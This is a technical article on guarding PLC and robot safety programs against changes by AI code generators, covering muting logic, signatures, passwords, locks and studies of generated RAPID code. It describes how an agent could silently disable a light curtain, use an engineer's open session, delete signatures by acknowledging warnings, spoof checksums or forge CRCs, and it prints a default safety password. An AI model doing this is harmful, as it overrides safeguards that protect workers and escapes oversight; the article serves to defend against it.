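The last row breaks the makers' rule because the standard signal overrides the safe signals, which show that something is in the opening. The designer meant this row for pallets, but it applies equally to a person. If the belt runs for 10 seconds in every minute, the curtain protects nobody during those 10 seconds, even if the standard program has no faults.

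Now an engineer asks a generator to stop the operator panel from flashing "conveyor stopped" between pallets. The generator finds the variable behind the message and changes one line of the standard program:

`Conveyor_Running := Auto_Mode;`

The message stops flashing and the pallets move as before. But `Conveyor_Running` is now true whenever the cell is in automatic mode. This mutes the curtain continuously, so the robot keeps moving if someone walks through the opening while the belt is stopped.

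The safety program has not changed, so its signature still matches the acceptance record. Diverse processing does not detect the error, because both calculations use the same wrong value. During acceptance, a tester who broke the beams with the belt stopped would have seen the robot stop. The same test would now fail, but a plant that repeats it only when the signature changes will not discover the failure.

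A human programmer could make the same edit, because neither the variable's name nor the line that sets it shows that a light curtain depends on it.

### Repairing the logic

A simple repair would be to allow muting for at most 8 seconds after `Conveyor_Running` changes from 0 to 1. The generator's edit would then mute the curtain once, when the cell enters automatic mode, instead of all day. But muting would still begin whenever the belt started, with or without a pallet, and standard code that switched the variable off and on would allow another 8 seconds of muting.

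The safety program needs its own evidence that a pallet is in the opening. A more thorough repair connects muting sensors to fail-safe inputs and requires them to respond in sequence, as in ABB's example:

`Muting = Pallet_Sequence_OK AND Time_OK AND Conveyor_Running`

`Time_OK` becomes false when muting has lasted too long. With the emergency stop released and the beams broken, the possible results are:

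| Pallet_Sequence_OK AND Time_OK | Conveyor_Running | Enable | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Robot stops |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Robot stops, even if the standard signal is wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Robot stops for a pallet |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Pallet passes |

The standard signal can now end muting but cannot start it. The generator's edit would leave the light curtain active when a person walks in, because a person should not trigger the sensors in the order that starts muting. Whether someone could slip in beside a pallet depends on the size of the opening and the position of the sensors, which program logic cannot correct.

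The repair costs money, and the cell loses some production time. Each muting sensor needs a fail-safe input, and someone with the safety password has to change and retest the safety program. A `Conveyor_Running` signal that is wrongly 0 will also stop the cell for a pallet, as the third row shows.

The time limit also makes the safety program depend on the belt speed. A pallet 1.2 meters long takes 6 seconds to pass a point at 0.2 meters per second, so a limit of 8 seconds leaves a margin of 2 seconds. If a generator later changes the standard program to run the belt at 0.1 meters per second, each pallet takes 12 seconds, which exceeds the limit and stops the cell. Somebody will then want to change the safety program to allow a longer muting time, even though the change to the standard program was harmless.

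With good sensors, the designer could also leave out `Conveyor_Running`. The safety program would then read one fewer standard signal, but if a pallet got stuck in the opening, muting would last a little longer, until the time limit ended it.

### Resets and operating modes

The reset button raises the same problem. The standard program has to light the reset lamp, so it can read when the safety program is waiting for a reset. If the reset signal also passes through the standard program, a generator asked to cut downtime could write code that sends a pulse whenever the lamp comes on. Edge detection would accept every pulse. The safety program could then restore the robot's permission as soon as the door closed, before anyone had checked that the cell was empty.

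Siemens recommends that the safety program read reset buttons and mode selectors directly, not through the standard program. The risk assessment determines which button may reset which safety function, so reassigning a button should change the signature and lead to a new acceptance test. Siemens makes an exception for modular machines and machines built in series, where reading these signals through the standard program makes the software less dependent on the wiring. It warns that the signature will then not reveal a wrong connection.

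Reading a button directly from an ordinary input does not fully protect the signal. According to Siemens' table of permitted access, the standard program can write to the process image of ordinary inputs, so faulty code could still simulate a button press. The standard program cannot write to the process image of fail-safe inputs. For a reset that allows a robot to move, the extra fail-safe input seems well worth its price.

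A standard mode signal is easier to tolerate. Siemens suggests joining the functions that always apply with AND and the alternatives for each mode with OR. For the robot cell, this gives:

`Enable = EStop_OK AND ((Auto AND Door_Closed) OR (Service AND Enabling_Switch))`

The enabling switch is a hand-held switch that a technician keeps pressed while working inside the cell. If `Auto` or `Service` is wrong, the robot can still run only with the door closed or the switch pressed, so the logic meets the makers' rule. But if the same mode signal also set the robot's speed limit, a wrong signal could leave a technician holding the switch beside a robot at full production speed. The safety program should therefore impose the low speed whenever the door is open, regardless of the mode signal.

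### The interface to fix first

Before anyone edits the standard program, the designer has to write down every standard signal that the safety program reads, what it means physically and the worst that a wrong value can do. A name such as `Conveyor_Running` is too vague, as the generator's edit showed. The designer also has to decide what the safety program should assume when a signal is missing. CODESYS, a widely used PLC programming system, applies substitute values when one of the two programs stops, and these should always be the cautious ones. For the repaired robot cell, the list could look like this:

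| Signal | Fixed meaning | Value if missing | Worst effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor_Running | Feedback from the motor shows that the belt is moving | 0 | Robot stops for a pallet |
| Auto, Service | Position of the mode selector | 0 for both | Robot stops, or accepts the safeguard of the other mode |
| Belt speed (not read, but the muting time depends on it) | 0.2 meters per second | Not applicable | Muting ends too early and the robot stops |

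The reset button is not on the list because it has moved to a fail-safe input.

The designer can check the last column by setting the true-or-false signals to every combination while the door is open or the beams are broken. Three signals have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, which is a good reason to keep the list short. This test does not cover every sequence of pulses. Signals that feed an AND and can only withdraw permission do not need sequence tests, because no sequence of their values can grant it.

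If a signal from the standard program could cause an injury, the code that computes the signal is part of the safety function. The designer has to move the signal to a safe input or subject that code to the same reviews, tests and access restrictions as the safety program. Otherwise, an AI code generator that can change only the standard program can still switch off a safeguard.

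## Signatures, passwords and locks on the safety program

Even with a well-designed interface, a plant must prevent unapproved changes to the safety program itself. Suppose somebody raises the muting time in the robot cell from 8 seconds to 20. A pallet stuck in the opening would then disable the light curtain for more than twice as long. The plant needs to be able to detect this edit and to stop unauthorized people from making it.

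Safety controllers use signatures to reveal changes to the safety program, and passwords and locks to limit who can make them. A safety signature is a short value that the engineering tool or the controller calculates from the safety program and its settings. If it differs from the value in the plant's records, the program or its settings have changed. The word "signature" is a little misleading because it suggests that a responsible person has approved the program, when the software calculates one for any program, good or bad.

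### Siemens' signatures

Siemens calculates signatures at several levels. A block signature covers one block of safety logic, such as the block that monitors the guard door. A parameter signature covers the safety settings of one module, such as the input module for the door switch. The collective signature covers the whole safety program together with the safety settings of the hardware. Engineers can also see a signature for each group of blocks, which excludes blocks the safety program does not use.

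These signatures respond to different edits, as some changes to the robot cell show:

| Change | Block signature | Parameter signature | Collective signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrites the guard door logic | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Someone changes a safety setting of the door's input module | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Someone gives that module a new safety network address | Same | Same | Changes |
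| Someone adds a standard routine that runs just before the safety program | Same | Same | Same |
| A generator rewrites the line that sets `Conveyor_Running` | Same | Same | Same |

According to Siemens, a block's signature changes only when the logic inside the block changes. It stays the same when someone changes the block's number, version or interface (the inputs and outputs through which other blocks pass values). A matching signature therefore does not prove that the block for a given door receives its signal from that door.

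A company that builds many identical cells can confirm that their modules have the same settings by checking that the parameter signatures match. The cells' collective signatures can differ even when the cells behave identically, because each module needs its own network address.

An engineer can attach standard routines, like the one in the table, that run directly before and after the safety program. They are a natural place for the code that passes standard signals to the safety program. In Siemens systems, adding such a routine doesn't change the collective signature, because the safety program still does the same thing with the values it receives. Loading the new call requires a stop, but engineers can then change the routine's contents while the machine runs. A generator could therefore rewrite the code that delivers signals to the safety program while the machine is running, without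 changing any signature.

Some Siemens controllers show the collective signature on a built-in display or a web page, so a technician can compare it with the acceptance record without opening the project. In the engineering tool, the overview of safety blocks and the comparison editor occasionally show different results for whether the project matches the controller. Siemens treats the comparison editor's result as decisive because only that editor takes the contents of the blocks into account.

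### Rockwell's signature and what it blocks

Rockwell's safety signature consists of an identification number, a date and a time. The controller calculates the number from the contents of its memory, according to Rockwell Automation's *View Safety Status and Signature*. An engineer can generate a signature only while connected to the controller, with the machine's program stopped and the safety program unlocked. There must also be no unfinished edits or forced safety values.

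Unlike a Siemens signature, a Rockwell signature also blocks changes. While it exists, nobody can edit the safety logic, force a safety input or output, or write to safety data from outside. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Application Protection* states that nobody can change the tag mappings or the definition of any standard tag related to a safety tag either, though the standard tag's value can still change.

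The block is only as strong as the protection against deleting the signature. Rockwell has a separate function for this, the safety lock, which bars changes to the safety program and also prevents anyone from generating or deleting a signature. The manual for the GuardLogix 5570 rates the combinations as follows, provided that the plant meets the manual's other requirements:

| Safety lock | Signature | Highest rating | Who can change the safety program |
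|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | None, development only | Anyone with access, even while the machine runs |
| On | None | PL d, SIL 2 | Anyone who can unlock the controller |
| Off | Present | PL e, SIL 3 | Anyone with access, after deleting the signature |
| On | Present | PL e, SIL 3 | Anyone who can unlock the controller, after deleting the signature |

Rockwell Automation states that SIL 3 requires the signature but not the lock. A plant can therefore run a safety function at SIL 3, the highest rating for machinery, on a controller whose signature anyone with access can delete. The rating describes how reliably the controller runs a program and gives little information about who can replace that program. A SIL 3 certificate is therefore not evidence that a code generator is unable to change the safety program.

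On newer Rockwell controllers, every safety element has its own signature, with an identification number and time stamp. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature Hierarchy* includes the list of mapped tags among these elements, so a reviewer can see whether the interface to the standard program has changed. The tool can also produce a report that shows changed elements in blue, unchanged ones in black, and those whose signatures it cannot verify in gray. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature States* rules out using gray signatures for certification.

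One cause of gray signatures is importing a project that already had a signature. Some generators may export a project to a file, edit the text and import the result. Somebody would then have to generate a new signature and check it, which is inconvenient but useful, even if the generator had changed only conveyor code.

A few edits do not change Rockwell's safety signature. From version 36 of the engineering tool, engineers can change the controller's slot number or network address without affecting it, according to Rockwell Automation's *Settings that Do Not Affect the Safety Signature*. To change the network mode, they must first delete the signature, but they can then regenerate it with the same value.

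### The chance that a change goes unseen

Two different programs can in principle have the same signature, because there are far more possible programs than signatures. If a signature has n bits and a change is random, the chance that the new signature equals the old one is:

P(unseen) = 1 / 2ⁿ

A random change to a safety program has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving a 32-bit signature the same and so going undetected. If a faulty tool made 1,000 random changes every day for a year, the chance that at least one would go undetected would be about 1 in 12,000.

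GuardLogix 5580 controllers use a 32-byte (256-bit) signature, which reduces the chance of an accidental match to about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The engineering tool displays only the first four bytes unless the engineer opens another window, so comparing only the displayed digits amounts to a 32-bit check. That is good enough for detecting accidental changes, and a tired engineer misreading a digit is a much more likely source of error than an accidental match.

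All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hit the old value. A common type of checksum, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), offers almost no protection against someone who is. Siemens mentions a CRC in connection with its log of safety changes. For two files of equal length, a CRC follows a simple rule:

CRC(file ⊕ d) = CRC(file) ⊕ L(d)

Here d is the pattern of bits that an edit flips, ⊕ means flipping those bits, and L is a fixed function that anyone can compute. After making an edit e, a forger looks for a second edit f, somewhere harmless in the file, for which L(f) = L(e). The two effects cancel, and the CRC returns to its old value. For a 32-bit CRC, this means solving 32 simple equations, which the forger can do by choosing 32 consecutive bits, perhaps in an unused constant. The forged program must still compile and run, so this is harder in a controller than in an ordinary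 file.

### Why a signature proves neither authorship nor correctness

A person or a generator that can edit and compile the safety program gets a new, valid signature, so hardly anyone would need to forge one. The signature contains no secret that only an authorized engineer knows, so it cannot show who wrote the program. Rockwell's date and time show when someone generated the signature, but not who did.

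The author of a cryptographic digital signature produces it with a private key, and others can verify that the signer had that key. Rockwell uses digital signatures for its own firmware. Its update tool checks where a firmware file came from before installing it, as Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for System Integrity* describes. The safety signature on the customer's door logic does not prove where that logic came from.

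FactoryTalk Design Studio, a newer Rockwell engineering tool, compares the signature in the controller with those the tool has issued, according to Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature Match*. This can reveal a program that came from another source. It cannot show whether an engineer or an AI code generator wrote the program if both work in the same tool.

A signature also does not show that the code is correct. A program with faulty logic gets a signature too, and a match at a later check shows only that the program has not changed.

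Rockwell Automation's *Studio 5000 Logix Designer V3132 Safety Routines Will Not Execute* (2020) reports a defect in the company's engineering tool. A command that compacts a project file could, with one option selected, leave a project whose safety routines did not execute. If an engineer then connected to the controller without loading the project and generated a signature, the signed project file would contain the defect, and a matching signature would not have revealed it. Rockwell told users to validate the safety application as its safety manual describes, and announced corrected software.

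### The acceptance test

A signature becomes useful when a plant ties it to a test on the real machine. Rockwell's procedure for a new safety program runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers write down what each safety function must do, program it and test it informally.
2. They generate the signature, which freezes the safety program.
3. They test the complete application against the written specification.
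4. They read the project back from the controller and compare it with the saved file.
5. They record the signature, arrange an independent review and lock the controller.

Engineers sign the safety program before the full test, so the results apply to one exact version. If a light curtain fails its test, they have to delete the signature, correct the program, sign it again and repeat the test. If an AI generator makes even a small, sensible fix after the test, the results no longer apply to the changed program.

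The test takes a lot of manual work. Engineers must switch every sensor and actuator signal used in a safety function, and check the reaction to faulty wiring and lost communication. Rockwell points out that shutdown functions need special care because normal operation rarely uses them. In the robot cell, the muting sequence runs hundreds of times a day during production, but years may pass before anyone breaks the beams in an invalid sequence.

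If the original file is still in its usual folder when an engineer reads the project back from the controller, the engineering tool may match the file with the controller's project and skip the upload. The engineer would then be comparing the file with itself. Rockwell therefore tells engineers to move the original file out of the folder first.

Engineers using FactoryTalk Design Studio must also confirm that the tool contains the ladder logic they meant to enter. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Concept* tells engineers to check safety settings in the controller before signing, because some values can change after loading. It also strongly recommends that several people review the code. This review is well suited to generated code, since a reviewer who did not write the prompt is less likely to share the assumptions behind it.

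From then on, somebody has to compare the signature in the controller with the recorded one after every download. Rockwell recommends keeping the record in a separate location for audits and in case of suspected tampering. If a plant stores the record in a text file next to the project, an AI agent tidying the documentation could update it along with the program, and the signatures would match again.

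### Acceptance after a change

Changes made after a system had gone into service accounted for a fifth of the incidents in the British study that IEC cites, so the rules for such changes deserve as much care as the first acceptance. Rockwell Automation's *Edit a Safety Application* requires an impact analysis to identify everything a change could affect. Engineers then have to test all the affected software and document their work, the test results and who authorized the change.

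The analysis for the longer muting time would start with the light curtain. Engineers would test whether muting ends on time when a pallet gets stuck, whether the cell stops for a person, and whether an invalid sensor sequence still counts as an error. They could probably skip testing the emergency stop if the analysis shows that it does not depend on the muting block.

Detailed signatures help limit this work. One benefit Siemens advertises for well-structured safety programs is that engineers can reuse accepted sections without accepting them again. If the signature of the door block matches the accepted one, nobody has to read its logic again. Engineers should still check the block's connections, because changes to the interface don't change the block signature.

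Edits to the standard program require much less checking. If engineers change only standard code offline and the signature still matches after loading, Rockwell lets them resume production at once. Online edits to standard routines do not need validation either. This exemption makes generated standard code attractive, because a plant can change the conveyor logic ten times in a day without repeating any safety tests.

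The exemption requires engineers to make sure that the timing and tag mapping of changes to standard routines are acceptable to the safety application. In the robot cell, this check is the only step in the procedure likely to catch the generator's edit to `Conveyor_Running`, and it depends on someone remembering that the safety program reads that signal.

### Siemens' two passwords

Siemens protects the safety program in the project and the safety program in the controller with separate passwords. Engineers need the first password to change safety logic or safety settings and to compile the result. Instead of this password, a plant can set up project protection that covers the safety data of all its controllers. Engineers need the second password, which belongs to the F-CPU, to load a safety program into the controller or to disable safety mode.

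This division lets a plant separate writing the safety program from loading it. A programmer in the office can prepare a new muting time but cannot load it into the machine, while a technician on the night shift can reload the approved program without being able to change it. The F-CPU password also identifies the controller, so every F-CPU on a network needs a different one. If all the cells in a hall shared a password, it would no longer help prevent an engineer from loading one cell's program into another.

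Disabling safety mode deserves the same caution as loading. Siemens intends this state for testing, and it lets engineers overwrite fail-safe inputs and other protected data by hand. A plant can remove the option to disable safety mode from the safety program, and Siemens asks for this in productive operation. Turning the option back on changes the collective signature, so a later check would reveal it.

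Siemens requires access protection only once a machine goes into productive operation. During commissioning, engineers may work without a password, as long as other measures keep people safe. They also make the most edits during this period and have the most reason to ask a code generator for help. An AI agent that joins the project then may find the safety program unprotected. Setting the passwords on the first day takes little effort and prevents this.

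A user with the "F-admin" right can restore a backup of the F-CPU through its web server, without using the engineering tool. This helps when, for example, hardware fails at night. But if a plant grants the right freely, guarding its two passwords is not enough to protect the safety program. An old backup could bring back a version that the plant has since corrected.

Finally, engineers can protect individual blocks with a password that is independent of the other two. Siemens recommends this to protect trade secrets and to prevent anyone from modifying an accepted block. However, reviewers without the password cannot read the block's logic.

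### Rockwell's lock

Rockwell's safety lock has one optional password for locking and another for unlocking. Passwords can have up to 40 characters but are not case-sensitive, according to Rockwell Automation's *Safety Lock/Unlock dialog box*. An eight-letter password therefore has 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possibilities, 256 times fewer than if it were case-sensitive, but a longer password easily makes up for this. Having no unlock password is a more serious weakness, because anyone with access to the project can then remove the lock from a menu.

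A locked controller accepts a new project only if its signature, the hardware series and the operating system version all match. An engineer has to unlock the controller to load anything else, and the download then deletes the old signature. The plant must validate the application again.

Rockwell Automation's *Change the Lock state of a Safety application* describes a dialog box with a checkbox for deleting the signature when unlocking the controller. An engineer who unlocks the controller for a harmless reason can therefore remove the evidence of the accepted version with one extra click. A plant that recorded the signature elsewhere can still detect a later change.

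When the lock is on, FactoryTalk Design Studio blocks the loading of a project that contains safety changes. When the lock is off, it only displays a warning about the signature. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature with Safety Changes* explains that the user can acknowledge the warning and load the project, which deletes the signature. A careful engineer would stop and think before doing so, but an AI generator instructed to get the new program running may acknowledge the warning and continue.

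When someone unlocks a GuardLogix controller and loads a project from a memory card, the controller takes its lock status, passwords and signature from the card. Whoever prepares the card decides how well the controller is protected afterwards, so a plant should treat these cards like copies of the safety program.

### PLCnext's two passwords

Phoenix Contact divides access much as Siemens does. PLCnext Engineer's *Safety PLC Password Protection* describes a project password for editing safety-related code and settings, and a controller password for writing to the Safety PLC, changing its operating mode or debugging it. Anyone can view the safety program and live values from the Safety PLC without a password.

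Unrestricted read access is a sensible choice for a plant that wants help from an AI code generator. If a robot has stopped and nobody knows why, the generator can read the safety logic, identify which condition is missing and suggest where to look. It doesn't need write access. Read access also reveals how the safeguards work, but so does the printed documentation.

PLCnext Engineer prompts for a new project password when someone first edits safety-related data, for instance by adding a Safety PLC to the project. It prompts for a new controller password when someone first writes a project to that Safety PLC. An agent that builds the project from scratch may choose both passwords. Users can change the project password later, but they need the old one. A person should therefore create the safety part of the project before any generator starts work on the rest.

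PLCnext also requires the user to re-enter the controller password after ten minutes of inactivity, and a similar timer with an adjustable limit applies to the project. However, the help for PLCnext Engineer 2025.6 says the controller logoff "will be implemented soon", so a plant that relies on it should first test it on its own version.

### What a logged-in session allows

A correct password shows that someone who knew it logged in, but not who or what is using the engineering tool afterwards. According to Siemens, access to the safety program in TIA Portal lasts until the engineer logs out, deletes the access rights from a menu or closes the program. An engineer might do none of these until the end of the workday.

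Other software on the same computer can use the open session. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard does not need the password, because somebody has already entered it. The agent can click on the same menus as the engineer, and the engineering tool usually cannot tell them apart. Rockwell's arrangement has the same result, because once a user has logged in, the engineering tool applies that user's permissions and, as Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for Identification and Authorization* puts it, "acts as your interface to the controller".

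Engineering tools also have official interfaces for other programs. Companies use Siemens' interface, Openness, to generate and edit projects automatically. According to Siemens' notes on version 21 of the safety software, as reproduced on the website Devicebase, other programs can now read the safety signatures in the project and switch a controller's fail-safe capability on or off.

Reading signatures automatically can help detect unexpected changes to the safety program. A simple script could record the collective signature before a generator starts on the conveyor code and compare it afterwards, revealing a change within seconds. Switching the fail-safe capability, by contrast, affects whether the controller has a safety program at all. A plant that lets an agent use Openness should find out which of these functions the agent can call while an engineer is logged in.

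Automatic logoff timers offer limited protection against an AI agent. They are meant for times when an engineer walks away and leaves the screen unlocked. An agent's continued work in the same window may count as activity and keep the timer from running out.

Logging out of the safety program before starting an agent is the safest habit, though it helps little if the agent has the password stored somewhere. For more lasting protection, a plant can use Rockwell's user management to give the agent its own account and deny that account the right to unlock the controller or to generate or delete signatures. This works only if the agent runs under its own account and not in a window that the engineer has opened for it.

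### Key switches

Many controllers also have a physical switch on the front, often with a removable key. While the switch on the GuardLogix 5570 is in the RUN position, nobody can change the safety lock, delete the signature or update the firmware. No password or open session can override this, because the switch has to be turned by hand.

People can forget to turn a safety controller's key switch back after programming. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to plant code in a safety controller at a petrochemical plant, where staff had left the switch in the position that permits programming.

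Generated code could make this lapse more common. If a plant loads new standard code several times a day, staff may avoid going to the control cabinet each time by leaving the switch in the REM (remote) position, which lets the engineering tool change the operating mode. Separate controllers for standard and safety programs would avoid the conflict, because the key on the safety controller could stay in RUN however often the conveyor code changed.

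### Logs of versions and interventions

A signature reveals a change only when someone compares it with an earlier one, so a plant also needs a change history. Keeping one will soon become a legal duty in the European Union under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January in the original text.

The regulation requires control systems to keep a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine has been put on the market or into service. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. Its only purpose is to show that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements if a national authority makes a reasoned request.

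A related requirement, on protection against corruption, is that the machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep this information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration. A collective signature on the controller's display helps identify the software, but it does not record past interventions or changes.

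Siemens' engineering tool can log which user changed or loaded the safety program. Engineers have to turn this log on, and Siemens advises doing so by the time the controller has its final name, because the log is linked to that name. Siemens forbids using the log to detect changes in the safety program. Engineers use the signature to detect a change, and the log can then help identify who made it.

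The Siemens log is part of the project, so it may be on an engineer's laptop when an authority asks about the machine. A machine builder who relies on it would at least have to keep the file for five years, through new laptops and changes of staff. Rockwell sells a separate server that tracks configuration changes centrally, which seems better suited to the purpose.

A log of user names can also attribute a generator's change to an engineer. If an agent lengthens the muting time in a session that an engineer opened, the log will probably show the engineer's name. The regulation requires data about the intervention and the software version, but it doesn't require the log to state whether a person or a generator wrote the code. A plant that wants to know this will have to give its generators their own accounts.

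## Robot motion programs and robot safety configurations

The robot in the cell has its own controller, which separates safety from ordinary code differently than a safety PLC does. On most industrial robots, engineers can write the motion program freely, but it runs under a safety configuration, a protected set of limits and zones. An AI that generates only motion code therefore doesn't write any safety code. Its motion code can still cause injuries, because the limits cover only some of the ways a robot can hurt people.

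### Code on one side, settings on the other

The large robot makers have their own motion languages, such as RAPID at ABB, KRL at KUKA, URScript at Universal Robots and TP at FANUC. A typical line of RAPID reads:

`MoveL p_place, v1500, z50, toolGripper;`

This moves the tip of the gripper in a straight line to the point `p_place` at 1,500 millimeters per second. The program can also loop, branch, read sensors and open the gripper.

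ABB's safety configuration, SafeMove, consists mainly of settings. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) lists maximum speeds, permitted joint angles, up to 16 zones and the shapes of up to 16 tools. The typical mistake is a wrong number or a badly placed zone, whereas in a safety PLC the safety side is also a program and can contain any mistake its logic allows. SafeMove also lets engineers combine its signals with AND and OR, so they can still write `A OR B` where the cell needs `A AND B`.

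SafeMove also checks the robot's motion, whatever code caused it. The main computer sends each commanded motor position to both the drive and a separate safety controller, and the drive reports the actual position. The safety controller checks that the two agree, and two processors compare the robot's position and speed with the limits. If v is the speed of a supervised point, the rule is:

v ≤ v_max, or the robot stops

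A limit on the robot's measured speed applies to every motion program, including a wrong one. In a safety PLC, the designer has to arrange the logic so that a wrong standard signal can only withdraw permission. The speed limit gives similar protection without that work, as long as the safety configuration describes the robot and its tool correctly.

### How the makers protect the configuration

Universal Robots protects its robots' safety settings with a password. Its *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* describes three independent passwords, for administration, operating mode and safety. *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings* explains that to change the speed limit, a user unlocks the settings, enters the new value, applies it and restarts. The default safety password, `ursafe`, is printed in the company's *Unlock Safety Settings*, so a language model trained on the manuals may well be able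 to reproduce it. The company tells users to replace default passwords before connecting a robot to a network.

The robot also displays a safety checksum, which serves the same purpose as a PLC's safety signature. Release notes reproduced by Devicebase mention an older four-character format. If the characters are hexadecimal digits, this format has only 65,536 possible values, which is enough to reveal most accidental changes but far fewer than a 32-bit signature allows.

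ABB divides responsibility for the safety configuration among several people. A user with the Safety Services right loads it, a technician tests it on the robot and marks it as validated, and the person responsible for safety then approves and locks it. The file must be edited in RobotStudio, ABB's engineering tool. If an agent changes a limit with a text editor instead, the file becomes invalid and the robot will not run with it. However, a robot with an unlocked configuration still runs in automatic mode and only displays a warning.

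FANUC's equivalent is Dual Check Safety (DCS). According to FANUC America's *Controls Integration*, DCS checks position and speed and immediately removes motor power if the robot violates a limit. A guide from the integrator RoboJob shows that the handheld teach pendant marks changed settings in red until the user presses "Apply" and enters a code number. A code generator that can only send program files to the robot cannot complete these steps.

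### What the motion program may select or trigger

RAPID has six commands for the safety controller. Five only read information: three kinds of checksum, the firmware version and the PIN code for the operating mode selector. A generated program could copy the PIN into a log that many people can read.

The sixth command starts a procedure that confirms the robot's position with a physical switch. If the switch signal does not arrive within 30 seconds, the robot stops. It can then move only in manual mode at reduced speed until someone completes the procedure.

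On one collaborative model, the motion program also selects the payload that the safety controller uses to calculate forces. After picking up a part, the robot lifts it in a straight line, and SafeMove compares the measured joint torques with the expected values. If they do not match, the robot stops. This is a good way to let generated code choose a value that affects safety, because the safety controller tests the choice against a physical measurement.

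The checksums offer weaker protection. ABB suggests that a safety PLC compare the robot's checksum with the expected one, but the PLC gets the robot's checksum through a RAPID variable, so it is a standard signal. A generated program could hide a change to the configuration by sending a stored copy of the old checksum.

The motion program can also influence the configuration before anyone loads it. RobotStudio can record a simulated movement and create a safety zone around its path. If the movement is AI-generated and its path passes through where an operator stands, the new zone will allow the robot to move there. Someone should draw the zones from the cell layout, or at least check the automatic ones against it.

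Tool data need similar care. SafeMove learns which tool is attached from safe signals, while the motion program has its own description of the tool. Suppose the configuration still describes an old gripper whose tip was 100 millimeters from the axis of the wrist, but the new tip is 300 millimeters away. When only the wrist turns, at 2.4 radians per second, the speeds are:

supervised speed = 2.4 × 100 = 240 mm/s

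actual speed = 2.4 × 300 = 720 mm/s

SafeMove would allow this movement under a limit of 250 millimeters per second. ABB requires the person responsible for safety to consider revalidating whenever someone replaces the tool or changes its coordinate system. A code generator can change the tool's coordinate system in ordinary program data.

### A command for 1.5 meters per second

Suppose the RAPID line above runs in a cell where SafeMove limits the tool to 250 millimeters per second, one-sixth of the commanded speed. The robot's response depends partly on SafeMove Assistant, a function that reads the limits and plans slower movements to avoid stops. By default, its target is 96 percent of the limit.

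| Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Automatic mode, assistant on | Moves at about 240 mm/s and finishes the job |
| Automatic mode, assistant off | Starts to accelerate, passes 250 mm/s and stops |
| Manual mode at reduced speed | Moves at no more than 250 mm/s |
| Automatic mode, assistant off, robot enters a slow zone at full speed | Crosses the border at 1.5 m/s and then brakes |

In the second row, a robot that accelerates at 5 meters per second squared reaches the limit after 0.05 seconds, having moved about 6 millimeters. SafeMove orders a stop within another 4 milliseconds, when the speed is at most 270 millimeters per second, so the robot never gets near the commanded 1.5 meters per second. At the limit, the moving arm has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it would have at the commanded speed.

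The case in the last row is more dangerous because the robot travels up to 6 millimeters before SafeMove triggers the stop, and then needs its full braking distance. ABB tells designers to leave room for this when they place a zone. They should calculate the margin as if the assistant were off, because it is not a safety function and an engineer can disable it with an ordinary system parameter.

Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* also describes limits on stopping time and stopping distance, which keep the robot slow enough to stop within them. With a stopping time limit of 300 milliseconds, the robot will not exceed the speed from which it can stop in that time, even if the program commands a higher speed.

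### Harm within the limit

A robot with a sharp tool can cut someone even when it moves within its speed limit. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the safety system neither protects nor monitors the end effector, the tool on the end of the arm. A force of 100 newtons exerts 100 times as much pressure through a blade edge of 1 square millimeter as through a surface of 1 square centimeter. ABB's calculator for permissible contact forces does not work for surfaces smaller than 1 square centimeter.

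A dropped part is also outside the limit. In RAPID, opening the gripper can take a single line:

`Reset doGripper;`

If generated code opens the gripper too early, a 10-kilogram box may fall from 1.5 meters. It lands at 5.4 meters per second with about 147 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 470 times what it had when the robot carried it at 250 millimeters per second. SafeMove limits the arm's movement but does not prevent the gripper from opening. Where a falling part could hit someone, the designer needs a gripper that holds when power fails, a barrier, or a safe signal that permits opening only in certain places.

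Slow robots can also trap people. ABB offers force supervision only on models built for contact with humans, so a large palletizing robot could crush a person against the fence at 250 millimeters per second without violating its speed limit. A zone that keeps the arm away from the fence would help, but the generator's program cannot create that zone.

### Two studies of generated robot programs

In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) tested whether a general language model could edit real RAPID routines from a German machine builder. They ran Llama 3.1 70B locally, gave it the company's rules and a few examples, and kept 1,720 routines for testing. A rule-based program checked the answers.

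| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change an argument, such as the speed, throughout a routine | About 99% |
| Insert a movement with an offset | About 91%, with several attempts |
| Write the reverse of a routine | About 77% to 83% |

The model only received and returned text, so it could not access any safety settings. Llama 3.1 is far behind current models, which would probably do better. But the easiest task included changing speeds, and the checker tested only whether the model had made the requested edit. Even if a model scored perfectly, whoever wrote the request would still have to decide whether the new speed was safe near a person.

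*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the generator more freedom. The system looks up ABB's documentation and 106 tested examples, writes a complete RAPID program, runs it in a simulated cell and corrects it from the results. Only one of five programs written without the documentation and examples passed a check of its content. All 21 programs written with them had a valid structure. The system also checks the meaning of the code before simulation. This review flagged four of the ten programs with logged review results for correction, for reasons that included unsafe movements and excessive speed.

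Simulation revealed errors that were not apparent from the code. In one task, the generator reused a release height meant for boxes 100 millimeters tall on boxes twice as tall. The suction cup was 60 millimeters below the top of the box and failed to release it. In another task, the robot had to stack 14 of the taller boxes. Two attempts failed because the robot could not reach some positions. A third stopped after six boxes when a wrist joint went out of range, and the final version placed all 14.

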